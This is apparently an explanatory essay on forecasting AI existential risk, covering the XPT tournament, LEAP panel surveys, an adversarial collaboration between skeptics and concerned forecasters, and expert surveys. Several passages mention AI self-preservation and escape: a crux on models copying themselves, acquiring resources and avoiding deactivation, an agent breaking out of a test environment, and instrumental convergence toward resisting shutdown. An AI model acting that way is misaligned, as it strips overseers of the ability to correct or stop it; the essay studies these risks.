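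The way the organizers asked for probabilities may matter even more. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. When people gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organizers, but that superforecasters and experts were probably less prone to it. That is likely, since both groups think about probabilities more than most people do. But even a tenfold effect would exceed the gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100.

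### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views, even among the most active participants. The institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates. Too few people had made both early and late forecasts on the short-run questions for the organizers to measure whether the groups converged.

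Karger and colleagues suspect that participants mainly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier to do when nobody will ever check a forecast. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

This is consistent with motivated reasoning, but there are other explanations. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it becomes very powerful should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People who overestimate how many others share their worry may have worried friends. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and AI risk is a common concern in that movement. The explanation also has to apply to both groups, because the superforecasters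 didn't change their minds either.

Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. One said he had waited more than a week for replies, had forgotten the details by the time they came, and had felt no connection with his dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another doubted that written comment threads could ever settle such complex disagreements. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

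The tournament may also have lacked the right experts. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worries about AI, noticed nobody on his teams with substantial expertise in machine learning. In his account, which Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, many superforecasters assumed that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look at it closely. He also thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. A participant who was less worried about AI complained in the Astral Codex Ten comments that most of the worried people had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. Both could be right, and if hardly anyone on a team knew how the systems worked, its members had little new information to exchange.

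The kind of discussion used in the tournament didn't produce agreement, but a better kind might. The next section describes a longer exchange about AI alone that the institute later held with 22 participants.

### Scoring people on what others will say

Ordinary accuracy scores are of little use for questions about 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed supplementing them with intersubjective accuracy, which measures how well a person predicts other forecasters' judgments. The XPT used a version called reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to what those groups actually forecast.

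The score depends on how well a person predicts each group's median forecast, not on the person's own forecast. The hope is that thoughtful people's answers will tend toward the truth, so that someone who understands the subject will also predict those answers well. But suppose Kemal thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and he knows both groups well enough to predict medians of 3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters. Yuki thinks the chance is 0.5% and assumes that everybody agrees with her. Kemal gets an almost perfect score, while Yuki gets a worse one because she is far off about the experts, even if the true risk is 0.5% and her own forecast is correct.

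The people who scored best in the XPT gave lower risk estimates than the others. The top fifth of the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of the AI experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. That group was only five people, so one or two unusual forecasters could have had a large effect on its estimate.

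Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, though better general judgment should have helped with both. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known what their friends would say. Their better score therefore may not mean that the best judges think the risk is low.

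The most worried participants assumed, as people often do, that others thought as they did, and this may also help explain their low scores. The assumption leads to large errors when someone's own views are unusual, so it would tend to keep these participants out of the top fifth whether or not their worry was justified. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the top scorers' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were below the medians of both groups, so they weren't just typical people who assumed that everyone was like them.

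Hadshar mentions evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also forecast short-run events more accurately. That would be a reason to trust the top reciprocal scorers' low estimates if accurate short-run forecasters also gave low estimates. There was no sign in the XPT's first real scores, three years later, that accurate short-run forecasters gave low estimates.

### The first 38 answers

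By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. (The total presumably counts different dates for the same question separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the participants' 3rd percentile.

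Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, respectively. The last question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
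| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. That would be 65-to-1 evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But AI abilities tend to rise together, and if the four misses should count as one, the evidence is closer to 2.5 to 1.

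Experts were less accurate than superforecasters about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second. The two groups may have been almost equally accurate overall partly because these differences offset each other.

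Combining the forecasts improved accuracy, as it had in earlier tournaments. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would put it ahead of roughly 84% of individuals if their scores followed a bell curve. But it was no more accurate than extending the existing trend, and individuals did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which simple rules predict well. Human extinction has no trend to extend, so forecasters have to rely on judgment, and the scores provide the least evidence about how good that judgment is.

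The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions gave different estimates of the various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero. With 169 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the result rules out a strong link but not a weak one. The accuracy scores are also a rough measure of skill, because they are based on 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI. For now, neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

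### LEAP's forecasts and how they have changed

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, makes forecasts for nearer dates, and some have already proved too low. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

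The miss is real but less dramatic than it sounds. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% meant solving five. The four leading models had each solved one before the survey, but they had solved three different problems between them. The median also hides a good deal of disagreement. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030. (A later section describes a flaw that came to light in one of LEAP's questions.)

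*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a survey of the panel that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question used a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. The best model's score was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the year-end forecasts.

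The experts' forecast for 2026 is also hard to reconcile with their answers about later years. They expected the figure to more than double in the last eight months of 2026, but their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the pace would have to fall to roughly one doubling every three years. Some panelists may have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, and medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent. Still, a forecaster who noticed the mismatch would probably want to change one of the two answers.

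The panel has revised its broader expectations upward. In mid-2025 and again in the 2026 survey, members rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("technology of the century") and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individually, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one point.

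The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by about half in nine months, mostly because superforecasters moved toward the experts. Four months of argument in the XPT had no comparable effect on estimates of risk. The comparison is loose, because how much AI matters is a different question from how dangerous it is. But it suggests that people may change their minds in response to events even when an opponent's arguments don't persuade them.

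The two groups now largely agree on timelines. The median expert in LEAP gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expects this around 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters give the same probability and a median year of 2047. To meet LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

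### Are the low risk estimates discredited?

One argument against the superforecasters' 0.38% is that they reached it by underestimating AI. On this view, they started from how often new technologies disappoint, so they were too doubtful about AI's progress on benchmarks and would be too doubtful about its danger as well. McCluskey's account of teammates who dismissed recent progress as hype supports this.

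But the superforecasters' low estimate doesn't depend much on AI staying weak. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, well before 2100, and even when they assumed AGI by 2070, they put extinction at only 1%. By their own answers, forecasting AI progress better in 2022 would have raised their estimate to 1% at most. A critic can reply that the same mistaken view of AI produced the 1%, which may be true, but the benchmark results can't establish that.

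How much the benchmark results should change a reader's estimate also depends on how much she trusted the superforecasters to begin with. Suppose she thought there was a 90% chance that the superforecasters' outlook on AI was the better guide and a 10% chance that the experts' was. Averaging their estimates with those weights, she would put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.64%. If she counts the benchmark results as 2.5 to 1 evidence for the experts, her estimate rises to about 1%. If she counts them as 65 to 1, it rises to 2.7%. Both calculations assume that whoever was right about progress is also right about danger, which is what the two sides disagree about.

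The opposite argument is that we can learn almost nothing about 2100 from misses on short-run questions, and there is good evidence for it. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on the 45 shorter-run questions, so the outcomes could hardly favor either side. Short-run accuracy also had no clear link to estimates of long-run risk.

However, this defense also removes the main reason for trusting the superforecasters, which was their record on short-run questions. If such a record is little guide to accuracy about 2100, their 0.38% never had more authority than anyone else's figure. But if it is informative, their record on AI now counts against them. Either way, anyone who relies on the low number has to defend the reasons behind it, and the same is true of the experts' 3%.

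When the tournament's results came out in 2023, Alexander partly deferred to them and lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20 and 25%. He didn't lower it further because of how McCluskey had described the arguments. The 2025 scores weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters in particular, but even the experts' estimate of 3% is far below Alexander's revised figure. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that some forecasters with strong records in Alexander's own contests, including a group called Samotsvety, gave higher risks than the average XPT superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that the pattern suited the reader's own views.

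More answers will come in 2030, when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, will judge whether AGI exists. Superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. His answer will again test both groups' views of AI progress, but only indirectly their views of the danger.

### Has this forecasting changed any decision?

In 2026 people in the effective altruism movement argued over whether forecasting research deserves its funding. Critics wanted proof that forecasts had improved specific decisions. Defenders said the research had informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but that they couldn't make most of the details public. In one public example, the XPT partly inspired Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to fund better AI benchmarks. But Open Philanthropy also funds the institute, so this example doesn't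 show that an outsider would act on the results.

Outsiders have been slow to do so. Karger cites research by Michael Horowitz and colleagues which found that US intelligence agencies didn't build crowd forecasts into their internal reports, although the forecasts were accurate. Analysts had little reason to take part, because a bad forecast could embarrass them and nobody would remember a good one. Decision-makers also wanted explanations with the numbers. Sarma and colleagues add that officials can rarely learn from a forecast what their own choices would change. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new law would lower it to 10% or leave it unchanged. They recommend asking for forecasts under different policies instead.

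Matt Clancy's 2024 analysis for Open Philanthropy shows how much a decision can depend on which forecasters one believes. Clancy asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that new biology could help people make deadly viruses. The annual extinction risk he derived from the XPT experts' forecasts was 140 times the figure he derived from the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' figure and values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to go faster. With the superforecasters' figure, that person would have to value the future enormously to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, although the tournament didn't establish which group's forecasts he should use.

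The disagreement makes no difference to other decisions. The XPT organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among catastrophic risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, despite disagreeing widely about the danger. A funder with a small amount to add could have acted without settling who was right. To find out whether forecasts change larger decisions, a funder or agency could write down its plans before seeing the forecasts, then compare those plans with what it does afterward.

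## A structured collaboration between opponents on AI risk

Four months of argument in the XPT hardly changed the views of the experts or the superforecasters. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The participants had to argue and also look for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute modeled the project on adversarial collaboration, which psychologists had developed for disputes among themselves.

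### Designing a test with an opponent

Researchers on opposite sides of a dispute usually run separate studies, and each side can choose the methods most likely to support it. Adversarial collaboration removes that choice by requiring opponents to agree on one design before anyone knows the results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea, and in 2001 he published an example with his opponent, Ralph Hertwig, and an arbiter, Barbara Mellers. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about why people sometimes say that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They agreed on the experiments but interpreted the results differently.

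Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) show in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* that the design can take a lot of work. Some of the team thought conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, some thought neither side was more rigid, and some blamed extremists on both sides. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, but the only one everybody accepted was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. A colleague who hadn't taken sides analyzed the data. Across two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives were slightly more rigid than liberals. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen conservative is more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51.4% of the time.

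The team had deliberately not decided beforehand how large a difference would count, so each camp could have read this result its own way. They eventually agreed that broad claims of a strong link are probably unwarranted. Another problem is that opponents may be able to agree only on a test that matters little to them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, warns that researchers who look for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can end up testing peripheral predictions. A theory can then fail the test without its supporters giving up anything important.

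*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of these projects. Most described only minor personal conflicts and more work at the start than in an ordinary collaboration. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit". The results are self-reported, and the sample includes only people who finished, so it leaves out any collaboration that ended in a quarrel. The study also didn't compare these scholars with opponents who debated in the usual way.

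### Double crux and passing for an opponent

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches double crux, a similar method for conversations. Two people look for a shared crux, a question whose answer would change either person's mind. Say Farid wants an AI company to delay a new model and Greta wants the company to release it. They find that Farid would accept the release if outside testers failed to break the model's safeguards within a week, and that Greta would accept a delay if the testers succeeded. They can now stop arguing about the company's motives and wait for the test results.

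People also try steelmanning, which means stating an opponent's case as strongly as they can. However, the strongest case Greta can think of may not be the one that convinced Farid. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter exercise, the ideological Turing test, in which someone writes answers as though she held the opposing view and judges try to tell them from those of real believers. If she passes, she understands the view well enough to imitate it, but her own beliefs may be no more accurate than before.

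Caplan's test at least produces a score, so researchers can use it to measure understanding. Support for double crux and steelmanning comes mainly from the people who teach and use them. The 2023 project used elements of all three but didn't test any of them separately.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in full, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The organizers recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project,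 recommended or approved the concerned participants.

The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. For eight weeks the two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of them into questions to forecast in about ten minutes each, and chose four questions to forecast in about an hour each. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

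Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that small convergence was partly due to the news. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave the policy response as their reason. Only one mentioned something a debate could teach, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. There was no comparison group of similar people who read the same news but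 didn't debate, so it is unclear how much the project itself contributed.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Some critics of the XPT suspected that its superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for worrying about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked both groups at the end to give the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants attributed much the same arguments to the skeptics.

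The concerned group argued that AI is advancing fast, that nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend), and that developers have incentives to be careless. They also relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would want resources and would resist being switched off. The skeptics reproduced these arguments too. One of them, whom the researchers call Blake, wrote in character and complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

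This is moderate evidence against a simple misunderstanding. It would be stronger if judges had compared the lists without knowing who wrote them, as in Caplan's test. Someone can also repeat an argument correctly without understanding why others find it convincing, and a few participants complained that the other side misunderstood them. But the skeptics had clearly encountered the arguments for concern, and they still put the risk near 0.1%.

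### How much is a crux worth?

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, they should have been able to name events that could happen by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. Karger and colleagues had argued in 2022 that tournaments should reward people for finding such early-warning indicators. The 2023 project went further and tried to measure how good each indicator was.

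A crux has to be reasonably likely to go either way, and the answer has to make a difference. Take someone who puts AI catastrophe at 25% and has found a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens she will move to 6.2%, and if it doesn't she will move to 29.7%. These figures fit together because their average, weighted by how likely each is, equals her present estimate:

$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% \approx 25\%$$

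Someone who is worried about AI risk can't consistently expect to become less worried on average, because if she did, she should be less worried already. By the same rule, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%.

The *value of information* is the amount of uncertainty that a person expects the answer to remove. Rosenberg and colleagues measure it on a logarithmic scale. If *p* is someone's probability of catastrophe, the log loss she expects on that question is

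$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For a crux with probability *c* that would move her to *p*₁ if it happened and *p*₀ if it didn't, the value of information is

$$H(p) - \left[c\,H(p_1) + (1-c)\,H(p_0)\right]$$

In the example, her expected loss is 0.562 now and 0.533 after she learns the answer, so the crux removes 0.029, or about 5% of her uncertainty. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. By this measure, half the concerned participants had a personal best crux that would remove at least 5.3% of their uncertainty, and half the skeptics had one that would remove at least 9.5%.

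The *value of discrimination* measures how much less two people would disagree after learning the answer to a question. The most useful question was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Blake gave this a 15% chance and Yael, a concerned participant, gave it 31.5%.

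| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

To weight the two possible gaps, the researchers combined Yael's and Blake's probabilities for the crux into one, 22%, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. That makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, 1 point less than now. The official figure is 5.35% of the disagreement, because the researchers measure how much each person's log score would improve by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. For two probabilities *p* and *q*, the two improvements add up to

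$$(p-q)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

For Yael and Blake this falls from about 1.13 to 1.07.

Most of the expected convergence comes from the case where METR doesn't find these abilities, which would reassure Yael. If METR did find them, Yael and Blake would be further apart than before. Using her own 31.5%, Yael expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points on average. Blake expects it to shrink by 1.8 points, because he thinks METR is less likely to find the abilities. The 1-point figure is a compromise between these two expectations, so even this modest convergence depends on which of them is right about METR.

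### What the groups expected by 2030

A near-term question could do far better. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a case in which Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so by 2030 they will almost agree, whatever happens. The participants found no question like this, which suggests that their disagreement isn't mainly about this decade, though they may have missed a better question.

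The table shows some of the medians. They come from different people in each column, so the figures in a row don't have to be consistent with one another.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
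| War between major powers for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

The groups disagreed strongly about whether the US would require testing, but learning the answer wouldn't have changed the median estimate in either group. Learning whether US economic growth would speed up, or whether AI would write apps and academic articles, wouldn't have changed the medians either. Arguing about these questions may therefore do little to settle how dangerous AI is.

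Participants were estimating what they would learn about the world if an event happened, not necessarily what the event would cause. Someone who thought AI regulation would help might still become more worried after a government introduced it, because governments might act only after something alarming had happened. Identifying a policy as a good crux therefore doesn't mean recommending it.

The figures are also rough. The organizers asked about METR's findings twice, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median probability was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version. The skeptics' estimate of catastrophe if METR found the abilities was 0.25% in the ten-minute version and 1% in the one-hour version. Each group had 11 people, so the exact ranking of most questions is not very reliable.

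### Waiting for one's own side to move

For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would become much less worried if alignment researchers did, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said such a change would make no difference to them. Learning the answer to that question would therefore widen the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

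Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence than to simply conform. Relying on other people's views in this way is still a problem for a group that wants to correct itself. If the concerned participants are waiting for five researchers to change their minds, and those researchers are also watching their colleagues, nobody may respond to evidence that ought to persuade them all. The concerned participants could guard against this by naming the evidence they expect would change the researchers' minds and watching for it themselves.

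### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the long run. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These included extinction, AI causing the population to fall by half, and AI causing average well-being to drop below 4 out of 10.

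| When the first of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group put the risk at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. (The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because its figures are medians.) The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Skeptics expected AI to be slow to acquire physical abilities and to spread through the economy. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

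Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, though the broader outcomes also narrow the gap somewhat. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 32% and 1%. Forecasts for the year 3000 are even harder to check than forecasts for 2100, so agreement about them is weak evidence that either group is right. The agreement may matter more for policy. Several skeptics called their own low estimates alarming, and one said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

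The wording also causes problems. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction misleading. The same reader asked whether AI has "displaced" humans if people follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests, or if people gradually become artificial intelligences themselves. Two people who date displacement to 2045 and 2450 may therefore be imagining different events.

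### Different starting points

The remaining explanation is that the groups disagree about more than AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted demonstrations.

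This fits what participants wrote, but it is the least tested of the explanations. The researchers inferred the starting points from a debate about AI, so they can't tell whether people brought these habits of thought to the subject or adopted arguments that suited conclusions they already held. One could find out by asking both groups to judge several unrelated disputes, some of which theorists got right and some wrong. If the concerned participants trusted the theorists more in every dispute, the difference would be general, and their scores would show whether it made them more accurate.

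The institute also wonders whether the two groups differed in personality, since the skeptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines. But most of the skeptics were experienced tournament forecasters, who usually spend hours on questions.

### Is debate useless?

After eight weeks, the median concerned participant's estimate was still more than 150 times the median skeptic's. This doesn't show that arguing about AI risk is pointless. The organizers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and most had thought about the question for a long time. The study didn't include people with views in between, who might be easier to persuade. The concerned participants also spent less than half as many hours on the project as the skeptics, though the skeptics moved no closer to the other group's view after 80 hours.

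The project completed only half of an adversarial collaboration. The participants designed the tests, but most of the results aren't due until 2030. Without new evidence, they could change their minds only if the other side's arguments were new to them or better than they had realized. Aumann's theorem doesn't predict agreement here either, because it requires identical priors, an assumption that *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls problematic in practice.

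Together with the XPT, the study suggests that well-informed, committed people are unlikely to converge on AI risk over months, even when they sit down together and listen.

### Forecasts that depend on test results

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what they would conclude from particular test results. One question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast again on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Most of the gap disappeared, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

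A test made up of day-long research tasks was much less useful, because many forecasters already expected AI to beat people at it by 2027. A developer that wants its tests to settle disagreements should therefore choose ones whose results are still in doubt.

The groups remained far apart on what faster progress would do to the world. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when assuming that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap didn't close. Experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. METR warns that medians from so few people are fragile,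 but the XPT also found more agreement about what AI will be able to do than about the consequences.

### Which cruxes recent events bear on

By 2026 AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people on questions due within a few months. This bears on the project's question about AI's forecasting skill, to which the concerned group had given a 33% chance of a yes and the skeptics 19%. Even a clear yes would have little effect on estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant would put it at 26% instead of 21%, and the median skeptic at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. AI's progress on unsolved mathematical problems bears on another weak crux. A yes on that question would put the skeptics at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, but would slightly lower the concerned group's estimate, to 20% from about 24%.

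LEAP's superforecasters gave AI's importance higher ratings in 2026, but this doesn't settle the skeptics' best crux, which is whether the median XPT superforecaster puts the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

The crux about METR is harder to settle than it looks. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment and into other computers would demonstrate only part of what is required to resolve the question, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought that evading shutdown might be much harder than the other two for the largest models, because they run on specialized hardware and moving one would take a team of human engineers.

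Even if the answer were clearly yes, participants could still disagree about what it meant. James, a skeptic, had already said that the abilities might exist only in a weak form, and that finding them would prompt people to improve their safeguards. Some concerned participants would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time, while others would conclude that dangerous AI was coming sooner than they had thought. The project recorded what each participant expected to believe after either answer, so the institute can check later whether their beliefs change as they predicted.

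## Surveys and insiders' reports on bias about AI risk

The 2023 project followed 22 people closely. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands, so they give a better picture of what people in the field believe and which beliefs go together. But nobody can score the answers for accuracy, and it is hard to tell from them who is biased. People who work on AI have also described the pressures on themselves and their colleagues, with details about money and competition that would not come up in a questionnaire.

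### Two outlooks among AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives average ratings for four of the statements.

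| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Field sees two clusters of belief in the answers. People in the first regard AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off. People in the second expect future AI to be an agent that is hard to control.

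The clusters exist, but they are loose. All three professional groups gave similar answers about self-preservation drives, although beliefs about these drives are supposed to help separate the outlooks. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, which the concerned participants in the 2023 project had used to argue that AI would resist being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for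 about 5% of the variation in the answers.

### Ignorance or selection?

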